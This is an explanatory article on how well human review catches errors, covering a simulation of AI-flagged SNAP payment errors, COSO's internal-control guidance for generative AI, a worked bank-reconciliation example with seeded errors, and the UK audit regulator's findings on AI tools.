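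The United States checks food-assistance payments through *re-performance* on a large scale. *SNAP Quality Control*, a page from the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), describes reviewers who interview households and verify their circumstances from several sources. States review about 50,000 cases a year, and the department rechecks about half of them. These reviews are used to calculate each state's *payment error rate*, the dollars overpaid and underpaid as a share of all benefits. If a state pays out $1,000 but gives one household $60 too much and another $60 too little, its rate is 12%, because the two errors are added together. USDA (2026) put the national rate for the 2025 fiscal year at 10.62%, or $10.1 billion. Most errors are unintentional, such as a caseworker miscalculating a household's expenses or a client forgetting to report a change in income.

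The payment error rate leaves out errors at or below USDA's tolerance, which was $58 in fiscal year 2026, unless the household was ineligible. It also covers only households that receive benefits. States sample denied, suspended and terminated cases too, but USDA's *SNAP Quality Control Annual Report FY 2022* lists a separate error rate for those. A state that wrongly turns a family away does not raise its payment error rate.

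### The 6% threshold

The federal government has always paid the full cost of SNAP benefits. A 2025 law, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, makes states with high error rates pay a share from 1 October 2027. The Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Reports a Farm Bill* (2026) gives the schedule:

| Payment error rate | State's share of benefit costs |
|---|---|
| Below 6% | 0% |
| 6% to just under 8% | 5% |
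| 8% to just under 10% | 10% |
| 10% or more | 15% |

A state that issues $1 billion in benefits would owe $50 million at an error rate of 6% and nothing at 5.9%, which was Nebraska's rate in 2025. For the first year, states can use the lower of their 2025 and 2026 rates. A rate of 13.33% or more in either year delays a state's payments until October 2028 or October 2029. A Senate committee has approved a bill that would postpone the start by a year for all states and later raise the maximum state share to 20%. The bill had not yet received a floor vote in early November 2026, according to KMUW's *A Farm Bill needs rural and urban support* (2026).

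States can lower the error rate by having an experienced worker check a case after the caseworker's decision but before any money goes out. They don't have enough staff to check every case, so they choose which ones to review and what to look for.

### Real errors and an imagined language model

In *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, Alex Chohlas-Wood of New York University simulated three ways of choosing which cases to review. The simulation uses errors that reviewers found in 2024 in the 48 contiguous states and the District of Columbia. The AI is a hypothetical large language model that would read the whole case file, compare the documents with the caseworker's entries and calculations, and flag specific discrepancies. No model read any files, and Chohlas-Wood instead created the flags by randomly leaving out some of the recorded errors and adding false ones.

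The alternative to AI in the simulation is a statistical model, trained on cases from 2022 and 2023, that ranks households by how likely their payment is to be wrong. The model doesn't point to a specific error, so the reviewer has to search the parts of the case that the state has chosen, such as earned income.

| | Risk-based review | AI-only review | Combined review |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people check | Chosen parts of the riskiest cases | The AI's flags | All flags, then chosen parts of the unflagged cases |
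| Share of detectable errors that the AI flags | no AI | 80% | 80% |
| Share of flags that are real errors | no AI | 80% | 80% |
| Reviewer time | 10 minutes per part | 5 minutes per flag | as in the other two |
| Chance of correcting a real error | 50% | 80% | 80% if flagged, 50% if not |

These percentages and times are assumptions, although a state's timing exercises informed some of them. They largely determine which approach takes less time. If 80% of flags are real errors and the reviewer corrects 80% of those, then at 5 minutes per flag she spends 5 / (0.8 × 0.8), or about 8 minutes, for each error she corrects. In an ordinary search, she would spend 20 minutes per corrected error even if every part she opened contained an error, and 200 minutes if one part in ten did.

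Review costs the state $30 an hour after federal reimbursement. The simulation leaves out the cost of building the AI system and the time caseworkers spend correcting errors.

### How many states get below 6%

In the simulation, 27 jurisdictions start at or above 6%. Combined review brings 26 of them below 6%, risk-based review 25, and AI-only review 19. In jurisdictions where both combined and risk-based review succeed, risk-based review typically costs about seven times as much as combined review.

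The starting point is probably too favourable. The public data leave out households that turned out to be ineligible, so the simulated error rates are usually a few percentage points below the official ones. WTOP News reports that only nine states had official 2025 rates below 6%, so the other 40 of the 49 jurisdictions in the simulation were at or above that level. Chohlas-Wood also uses hindsight to pick the best set of case parts to search, whereas a state would have to pick one in advance.

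The cost difference may matter more for a state's staffing than for its budget, because even the more expensive review generally costs much less than the smallest penalty. A state that can hire enough reviewers could afford to review cases without the AI.

Chohlas-Wood then changed the assumptions one at a time. The table shows how many of the 27 jurisdictions got below 6%.

| Changed assumption | AI-only | Combined | Risk-based |
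|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19 | 26 | 25 |
| AI flags 60% of detectable errors | 17 | 25 | 25 |
| AI flags 100% of detectable errors | 21 | 27 | 25 |
| Reviewers correct 60% of flagged errors | 17 | 24 | 25 |
| Reviewers correct 100% of flagged errors | 21 | 27 | 25 |
| AI can detect only policy, data-entry and calculation errors | 14 | 25 | 25 |
| AI can also detect information that applicants left out or got wrong | 27 | 27 | 25 |
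| Ordinary searches succeed 80% of the time | 19 | 27 | 27 |

A hypothetical example shows why combined review suffers less when the AI misses errors. Suppose a state has 100 equally large errors, each in a different case, and 70 of them are detectable from the file. The AI flags 56 of those 70 (80%) and reviewers correct about 45, so AI-only review leaves 55 errors. Combined review also searches the unflagged cases and corrects half of the 44 errors in them, which leaves 33. If the AI flags only 60% of the detectable errors, AI-only review leaves 66 errors, 11 more than before, and combined review leaves 37, an increase of 4.

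However, nobody searches flagged cases for other errors, so even a false flag can let an error through. If the AI wrongly questions a household's rent, the reviewer dismisses the flag, and nobody checks that case for an undeclared wage.

Chohlas-Wood also tried a version of combined review in which reviewers work through all cases in order of risk and search the unflagged parts of flagged cases, so that one flag doesn't end the search. This version brought all 27 jurisdictions below 6%, including the District of Columbia, which narrowly missed that mark under the main version. It usually took more staff time, so it would cost a state more.

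The tests leave out several ways in which the AI could help less than expected. They never lower the share of flags that are real, although more than half of the errors reported by the automated checker for patient messages did not match the physician's. If only 20% of SNAP flags were real, reviewers would spend about 31 minutes checking flags for each correction instead of 8. The tests also raise the success rate of ordinary searches but never lower it, although reviewers may well search a case less carefully when they know the AI found nothing in it. If they corrected a quarter of the errors in unflagged cases instead of half, combined review in the example would leave 44 errors instead of 33.

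### Errors that leave no trace in the file

Even with perfect detection, where the AI flags every error that the file reveals, AI-only review leaves six jurisdictions above 6%. If a caseworker types the wrong wage from a pay stub, a model can find the error by comparing the entry with the stub. If an applicant never mentions a second job, the file has no pay stub for it, so the file is consistent even though the payment is wrong. In the example, perfect detection leaves 30 errors that the file doesn't reveal, plus 14 that the AI flagged but reviewers failed to correct.

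A reviewer doing an ordinary search can find some of these *omissions* without a visible discrepancy. For example, she may ask about undeclared income because the household resembles others that turned out to have it. But in the simulation she is as likely to correct an undeclared job as a typing error (50%). That seems optimistic for a ten-minute check, especially if she has only the documents that the AI has already read. If she corrected only 10% of the invisible errors in the example and still half of the others, combined review would leave 45 errors instead of 33. An undeclared job may often be a *shared blind spot*, which only information from outside the file can remove.

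In the simulation, perfect detection raises the number of jurisdictions that succeed with AI-only review from 19 to 21. Access to the missing information raises it to 27, even though the AI still overlooks a fifth of what it could detect. A state might therefore gain more by connecting its system to wage records than by buying a better model. Arizona now continuously checks recipients' income against wages that employers report, according to the Cato Institute's *States Are Working to Reduce SNAP Payment Errors*.

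### What states have reported so far

States are already buying AI systems to catch errors in food-assistance payments. Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026) calls them "untested", and no state appears to have published a pilot that measures how many errors its system finds and misses.

Michigan's system most resembles the one in the simulation. It combines AI with fixed rules to look for errors and inconsistencies before a worker approves a case. *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* (Blake, 2026) reports that the system did 17,500 reviews in three months and identified $150,000 in potential errors. It is unclear whether the $150,000 comes from all of those reviews or how much of it people confirmed. The state has not disclosed how often the system flags a correct case. The American Civil Liberties Union's Michigan branch has asked for evidence that the system works,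 particularly on complicated applications and those from people whose first language isn't English (Michigan Public, *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments*, 2026).

Nevada's system, from the software company SAS, gives each case a risk score, so it is closer to the risk-based review than to the language model in the simulation. SAS (2026) says that caseworkers using the system found $130,000 in monthly overpayments within two months. It does not estimate how many errors they missed or mention underpayments.

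A falling error rate would not by itself show that an AI system works. The Cato Institute, which opposes delaying the new charges, counts 38 states and the District of Columbia with lower preliminary rates for 2026 than for 2025. Indiana's rate fell from 9.77% to 6.06% after it funded 65 positions for a team that reviews cases before payment, but the state also added alerts for common errors. To isolate the effect of AI, a state would have to randomly assign cases to review with or without it, then audit both groups.

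A pilot would also need to follow the households that the system flags. A false flag can lead to a request for more documents, and an eligible family that doesn't send them in time may lose its benefits. Because the payment error rate covers only households that receive benefits, such losses could lower the state's rate. Chohlas-Wood recommends that pilots measure delays, paperwork and access to the correct benefit as well as errors.

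### Sampling the unflagged cases

A state can estimate what its AI misses by fully redoing a random sample of unflagged cases. If a share *p* of unflagged cases contain an error, the chance that *n* randomly chosen ones are all correct is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So if a sample of 300 cases contains no errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate among unflagged cases is about 1%. At any higher rate, a sample with no errors would turn up less than 5% of the time.

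A 1% limit still allows for as many as 1,000 errors among 100,000 unflagged cases. A single error in the 300 cases would raise the limit to about 1.6%, and SNAP errors are so common that a state should expect to find several. If 15 of the 300 cases were wrong, the estimated error rate would be 5%, with a 95% interval of roughly 3% to 8%.

A state could then estimate the AI's detection rate. Suppose the AI flags 2,000 of 10,000 cases, and a full check confirms an error in 800 of them. If 5% of the other 8,000 cases contain errors, the AI missed about 400, so it found 800 of about 1,200, or 67%. Given the sampling interval, the detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to 77%.

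The calculation works only if every unflagged case has the same chance of selection. If a supervisor picks 300 files that are quick to check, she may get mostly pensioners with one fixed income, and finding no errors would tell her little about families with three changing wages. If she picked the riskiest files instead, she would find more errors to correct but would overestimate the error rate unless she adjusted for how she chose them.

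The person checking the sample also must not know the AI's verdict. If she knows the AI found no error, she may expect the case to be correct, stop early, and miss the same errors the AI missed. Hiding the verdict isn't enough if the batch contains only unflagged cases, because she can guess it. Mixing in flagged cases without labels would prevent that.

Even a careful checker can miss errors, so the rule becomes 3/(*n* × her detection rate). If she finds only half of the errors, 300 apparently clean cases support an upper limit of about 2% on the error rate. If she rereads only the documents in the file, her detection rate for undeclared jobs is close to zero, and she can't put a useful limit on those errors however many cases look clean. The state's quality control reviewers avoid much of this problem because they also interview the household.

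States could therefore test the AI with the audits they already perform, which total 50,000 a year, or an average of roughly 940 per jurisdiction. A state could record whether the AI flagged each case, withhold that information from the auditors, and compare it with their findings once the audits are finished. The state would also have to record which unflagged cases had received an ordinary review, because a reviewer may already have corrected an error that the AI missed.

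## Internal control guidance for generative AI and the redesign of checks

A company relies mostly on its own *internal controls*, the rules and checks meant to keep its operations and accounts reliable. No government auditor recalculates a random sample of its payments every month, as states do with food assistance. Many companies base their controls over financial reporting on a framework from COSO, the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission, which is sponsored by five private-sector bodies for accountants, auditors and finance executives. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (February 2026) applies that framework to language models and similar systems. Three professors of accounting or auditing wrote it with a finance director at Meta and a managing director at the accounting firm Ernst & Young.

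### Eight uses and 17 principles

COSO sorts generative AI by what it does, because product names change quickly. The table lists the eight capability types, with an example of each and one of the checks COSO suggests for it.

| Capability type | Example | Suggested check |
|---|---|---|
| Data extraction and ingestion | Reading details from customers' emails | People review fields in which the AI has low confidence |
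| Data transformation and integration | Applying the same product categories across several online shops | Compare the data before and after the change |
| Automated transaction processing and reconciliation | Matching invoices to purchase orders | Redo some reconciliations by hand |
| Workflow orchestration and autonomous task execution | Running reconciliations and assigning the follow-up work | Simulate changes before they go live |
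| Judgment, forecasting and insight generation | Predicting customer demand | Compare forecasts with what happened |
| Monitoring and continuous review | Looking for equipment faults in sensor data | Test detection on past data |
| Knowledge retrieval and summarisation | Condensing a new privacy regulation | Check that the sources are complete and current |
| Human–AI collaboration | Helping a programmer write code | Verify the output before it enters official records |

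One process can use several types, and an error in an early step can make a later check useless. In COSO's example, a tool that extracted discount terms from contracts misread a supplier's new wording as "no discount". If a second tool then compared the supplier's invoices with those extracted terms, an invoice at full price would look correct, and someone would have to go back to the contract to find the error.

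COSO's general framework has 17 principles in five groups: control environment, risk assessment, control activities, information and communication, and monitoring. The AI guidance keeps all 17 and explains what each requires of a company that uses generative AI. For example, under Principle 9, companies should identify significant changes, which with AI include a new model version or an edited prompt. The company should reassess the risk before the change affects its work. For Principle 10, which covers the choice of controls, COSO advises companies to treat AI output as a claim that needs evidence and to match the amount of human checking to the risk.

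According to COSO, human review ranges from full re-performance of the AI's output to risk-based sampling of exceptions. If a person needs three minutes to redo one match between a payment and an invoice, redoing 1,000 takes 50 hours, while redoing 20 exceptions takes one hour. COSO gives no rule for choosing how much to review within this range. A company that samples only exceptions learns nothing about the matches that neither the AI nor a rule marked as doubtful.

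COSO also distinguishes reliance on AI from non-reliance. A company relies on AI if the AI matches entries to documents and a manager approves them using only its output. It does not rely on AI if the person responsible redoes all or a sample of the matches and documents the result. In that case, COSO says the company may need proportionately less evidence that the AI works. That makes sense if the person redoes every match. But if that person redoes 25 of 1,000, the AI's output is still the only evidence for the other 975, and an auditor should probably treat those as reliance even if the company does not.

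### Recommendations without detection rates

COSO recommends five main ways of checking AI: human review, tests on known cases, comparison of several models, monitoring for unusual output, and validation by an outside party. It describes them as emerging industry practice and gives no detection rate for any of them. Its case examples include no company names or error counts. All the recommendations therefore rest on professional judgement.

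Other studies' measurements partly support some of these controls. In Ahuja's finance tests, sending only low-confidence answers to people roughly halved the amount of review but sometimes left too many errors. Several models together found more of the errors Litvak planted than the best single model did, but they all missed the same few omissions. Ahuja's results also support repeated testing, because some tools gave different answers between runs.

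The evidence for training is less encouraging, since physicians with 20 hours of AI training still lost accuracy when a model gave them wrong recommendations. COSO offers no measurements of how well committees, named owners or warnings on unverified output work. These controls may well help, for instance by giving someone the authority to switch off a faulty tool, but a company can't assume they raise the detection rate.

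### A promise, a mechanism and evidence

A company may promise in its policy that a person reviews all AI output. To keep that promise, it needs a mechanism, such as a named reviewer with enough time and access to the source documents, and software that won't post an entry until the reviewer approves it. It also needs evidence that the review finds errors.

Sullivan & Cromwell's lawyers on the Prince Global case did not keep the firm's strict written promise. In *Concord*, Latham's staff checked the citations by hand but missed a completely wrong title. A company that asked only whether a review had taken place would have found the problem at Sullivan & Cromwell but missed the one at Latham.

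Most measures COSO suggests concern the AI or the mechanism. They include the accuracy of extracted fields, the share of decisions with a reviewer's sign-off and the share of staff who have completed training. The percentage of summaries that need correction during review is ambiguous evidence of detection, because it falls both when the AI improves and when the reviewer becomes less careful.

COSO's suggested measures don't include the share of the AI's errors that the human reviewer finds. COSO recommends occasional reviews of how effective the people operating a control are, but doesn't explain how to measure this. It also recommends keeping prompts, outputs, model versions and the reasons for overriding the AI. Those records can help a company reconstruct what a reviewer saw when she approved an entry, but she leaves no record of an error she didn't notice.

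### A monthly reconciliation in three versions

Suppose a company has 1,000 lines on its bank statement each month. To reconcile its accounts, a preparer matches each line to an entry in the company's ledger and explains any differences, such as a cheque that the bank has not yet paid. This is meant to expose errors in the ledger, but the preparer can also make mistakes. If two suppliers each charge $4,000, the preparer may match a payment to the wrong invoice, and the totals will still agree.

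In the first version, an accountant does the matching in 20 hours and gets 20 lines wrong. A manager reviews the result in two hours, finds 12 of the errors and misses eight.

In the second version, an AI does the matching and gets only 10 lines wrong. The accountant spends four hours on the lines the AI couldn't match, and the same manager reviews and signs. If she still finds 60% of the errors, she misses four. But the accountant can't explain the AI's matches to her, because he didn't make them, and the AI may supply a plausible reason for every line. If her detection rate falls to 20%, she misses eight errors, as many as before. If an update then raises the AI's errors from 10 to 40, she misses 32.

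In the third version, the AI still does the matching, but the manager redoes 100 selected matches from the source documents. A colleague plants *seeded errors* to test whether she finds them, and the company retests the AI whenever the model changes. All figures in the table are hypothetical.

| | Person prepares, manager reviews | AI prepares, same manager signs | Redesigned control |
|---|---|---|---|
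| Staff hours per month | 22 | 6 | 10, plus retests |
| Errors before review | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Errors that escape | 8 | 4 to 8 | about 4, if the selection is good |
| Knowledge of the detection rate | little | little | an estimate from seeded errors |

**Re-performance.** The manager picks 60 matches that are likely to be wrong, or costly if they are, such as large payments, new suppliers and differences that the AI attributed to timing. She adds 40 at random. For each of the 100, she finds the right ledger entry herself before looking at the AI's choice, so that it doesn't influence hers. At three minutes each, this takes five hours, compared with two for the old review.

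If the 60 risky matches contain six of the 10 errors and she finds them all, four remain among the other 940. The 40 matches she checks at random from those 940 have an 84% chance of containing none of the four. This random sample is more useful for estimating the error rate among the 940 than for finding the errors, as with a random sample of unflagged food-assistance cases.

The main weakness is how the matches are selected. If the 60 risky matches contain only two errors, about eight go undetected, and the redesigned control is no better than a reviewer signing off without paying attention. Re-performance also can't find a transaction that appears in neither the bank statement nor the ledger, such as a cash sale whose proceeds an employee pocketed.

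The company could make the selection easier by giving the AI fewer lines to match. COSO advises companies to consider whether simpler technology would be more reliable. Ordinary software might match 800 of the 1,000 lines by exact amount and reference number, leaving 200 for the AI. By re-performing 100 matches, the manager would then check half of the AI's work instead of a tenth.

Each month, a colleague seeds errors by changing five of the correct matches that the manager is about to redo. The colleague keeps a list of the changes and reverses them before anyone posts the result. This takes about an hour. A manager who starts from the documents should find nearly all of the seeded errors, so a low detection rate would suggest that she is reading the AI's answer first.

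One month of results is too little to estimate her detection rate precisely. If she finds four of five errors, the estimate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 38% to 96%. If she finds 48 of 60 over a year, the interval narrows to 68%–88%. At a detection rate of 80%, she would find about five of the six errors in her risky selection, and about five of the AI's 10 errors would go undetected instead of four.

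Seeding can also create a real error if the colleague forgets to reverse a change. The manager may look harder because she knows about the test, and the added errors make errors more common, which tends to raise the detection rate. The colleague also has to imitate the AI's mistakes, because swapped digits would mostly test whether the manager can still catch an accountant's slips. COSO recommends test populations to measure how accurate and complete the AI's output is, and a company could test the person who reviews that output in a similar way.

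The company keeps 300 past matches with verified answers, including difficult ones, and tests every new model version on them before using it. Verifying the matches takes about 15 hours at the start, and someone has to add new cases as suppliers and document formats change.

The test will probably catch a large deterioration but can miss a moderate one. Suppose the old version gets 1% of such matches wrong and the new one 3%. The company would expect three errors from the old version and nine from the new one. If it rejects any version that makes seven or more errors, it will catch the deterioration about 80% of the time and wrongly reject a version as good as the old one about 3% of the time.

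The vendor may also update the model without telling the company. COSO describes a legal team that found, through quarterly monitoring, that a vendor's update had made the team's contract tool less accurate. The team restored the old version within 24 hours, but such a fault could go unnoticed for up to three months between quarterly checks.

Changes inside the company need the same test. If the queue of doubtful matches grows too long at the end of the month, someone may lower the confidence threshold for the AI to post a match by itself. COSO recommends that several people approve such changes, and that whoever configures the AI does not also review its output. After a model change, the company should be cautious about relying on the manager's past results with seeded errors, because the new version may make mistakes that she is worse at noticing.

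The redesign is not always worth the extra time. If the manager still finds 60% of the AI's errors in her old two-hour review, she misses four, the same number as under the redesigned control with a good selection, and the old review takes four fewer hours a month. It would be sensible to measure her detection rate first by seeding errors in the existing review, and to add re-performance only if the rate has fallen.

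### Showing the evidence for and against

In all these versions, the AI proposes one match for each line. It could instead show the manager several candidates with the evidence for and against each, for example that the amount agrees but the date is 12 days off.

Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, tested this kind of advice on a different task. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to let users report illegal content and explain why it is illegal. The researchers recruited people in Germany, presumably mostly non-lawyers, and analysed data from 450 of them, 150 in each of three groups. Each participant saw a mock social media feed with ten harmless posts and two illegal ones, and had to choose the provision of German law that each illegal post violated.

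One group worked manually. For the second group, the AI highlighted a single provision and explained its choice. For the third, it gave arguments for and against several provisions without highlighting any. The AI was right about one of the two illegal posts and wrong about the other. On the post it got wrong, it gave the third group the stronger arguments for the wrong provision.

| | One suggestion with an explanation | Arguments for and against |
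|---|---|---|
| Chose the right provision when the AI was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Chose the right provision when the AI was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Median seconds when the AI was right | 204 | 236 |

The difference of 28 percentage points when the AI's advice was wrong is large and statistically significant (p < 0.001). Wrong advice was most harmful when it was nearly correct, for example when the AI suggested incitement to crime for a post that incited hatred, and arguments for and against helped most in these cases. The difference of 4.7 points when the advice was correct could be due to chance (p = 0.192), but the experiment was too small to establish that the two kinds of advice work equally well.

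Taken at face value, the percentages imply that arguments for and against lead to more correct choices overall if the AI is wrong more than about one time in seven. In the reconciliation example, the AI is wrong in 1% of its matches, so showing alternatives for all 1,000 would probably waste time. It might help with the 60 risky matches, where the AI is wrong 10% of the time and an error could matter more than a few extra minutes.

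It is unclear which part of the design helped. The third group saw more arguments but also had no highlighted answer to accept, and removing the highlight alone might have produced the improvement. The accuracy tests compare only the two AI groups, so they can't show whether either kind of advice is better than none. The researchers also excluded people who reported harmless posts, which leaves little evidence about false alarms.

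Participants' written reasons did not improve with either kind of advice. Sekwenz and colleagues write in their abstract that a single explained suggestion can lead to worse reasons than manual work, but they found no reliable difference, and the manual group's reasons were rated slightly lower on average. A company that asks reviewers to explain their approvals should therefore not treat a well-written explanation as proof of a correct decision, or expect better AI advice to improve the explanations.

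### What the UK audit regulator found

Outside auditors examine a company's accounts and often test its controls. Audit firms now use AI in this work, so they face the same question as their clients about how it changes error detection.

In June 2025, the UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), published a review of how the six largest firms certify automated tools before using them in audits. Accountancy Age's *Big accountancy firms fail to monitor AI's impact on audit quality* (2025) names the firms as Deloitte, EY, KPMG, PwC, BDO and Forvis Mazars. The regulator found "no formal monitoring performed by the firms to quantify the audit quality impact", according to Scottish Financial News' *FRC*. The firms mainly tracked how much staff used the tools, for licensing purposes.

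This does not show that the tools made audits worse. The firms do have a certification process. The review covered automated tools in general, not only language models, and it is more than a year old, so some firms may have started measuring the tools' effect on audits since then. But in 2025 the firms could not use their monitoring to show that AI helped auditors find more misstatements, or that it didn't lead them to miss some, because the number of users can rise in either case.

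The FRC (2025) released its first guidance on AI in audits alongside the review, to support innovation and clarify what firms need to document. It has since added guidance on generative and agentic AI, with examples such as summarising board minutes and reviewing contracts. ACCA's *FRC guidance on AI tools in audit engagements* explains that firms still use professional judgement to decide how to gain confidence in a tool's output, and that they remain accountable for the audit. Under the FRC's guidance, as under COSO's, a firm has to find out for itself whether its checks work.

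### Why companies add AI to old checks

A survey by Sapio Research suggests that many companies keep their old processes because redesigning them is harder than adding AI to them. In July and August 2026, Sapio questioned 1,000 senior managers responsible for IT, operations or transformation at American, British, German and French companies with at least 1,000 employees. Petersen (2026) reports in *The Data Says It* that 79% say adding AI to existing processes meets less internal resistance than redesigning them, and 61% say redesign can't keep up with the pace at which they need to adopt AI.

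Help Net Security's *AI compliance issues hit 2 in 5 large companies* reports that two-thirds of the managers said compliance concerns were slowing the redesign, and that they expected to need four years on average to adapt their most important processes. Most of the money goes to infrastructure, licences and models.

Camunda, which sells software for redesigning business processes, commissioned the survey, and Petersen ends by promoting one of its products. The survey also relies on opinions. In the past year, 40% of the companies reported an AI-related compliance or governance problem, and 84% of those blamed their processes at least in part. But nobody checked the causes or compared companies that had redesigned their processes with those that hadn't. EconoTimes' *78% of Large-Company Process Decision-Makers Say Redesign Is Needed* adds that the four countries do not represent business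 leaders worldwide. The answers about internal resistance seem more believable than those about failures, because managers can observe resistance directly.

Sapio also surveyed 5,000 employees who use AI or automation at work. Help Net Security reports that some redo work by hand when they can't tell how the AI reached its answer. This informal re-performance may catch many errors. But if employees don't record their corrections, their managers will think the AI is more accurate than it is, and might cut the time employees spend correcting it.

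### The case for keeping existing controls

A company may still have good reasons to leave its controls alone for a while. Its staff know how the old checks work, and its auditors have already tested them. A new monthly control runs only three times in its first quarter, which gives the company little evidence about it. The redesign also takes experienced staff's time while they are learning to use the AI, and the new control may have its own faults.

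Existing checks can catch errors introduced by AI. COSO describes an accounting team whose AI estimated expenses from past invoices. When a supplier switched from monthly to quarterly bills, the AI stopped recording the monthly expense, an omission that left no incorrect entry for a reviewer to see. The team caught it in its usual month-end comparison of actual and expected totals. It kept that comparison and added alerts for changes in billing patterns. But such comparisons catch only errors that are large enough to stand out. If an account normally varies by $10,000 a month, nobody is likely to investigate a missing $2,000.

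Whether earlier tests of a control remain valid after a company introduces AI depends on how the control works. A comparison of totals works in much the same way whoever prepared the figures. But a manager's review worked partly because an accountant had opened the documents and could answer her questions. Once an AI matches the documents instead, earlier tests of her review are weak evidence of how many errors she will find.

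The company could keep the accountant's reconciliation for the first three months and have the AI do the same work separately. This takes 20 hours a month, the same as before. If the accountant makes 20 errors and the AI makes 10 different ones, they will disagree on about 30 lines, which someone can settle from the documents in an hour and a half. The comparison will miss any line that both get wrong in the same way, as in the paired-error audit, so the company would still need to check some of the lines where they agree.
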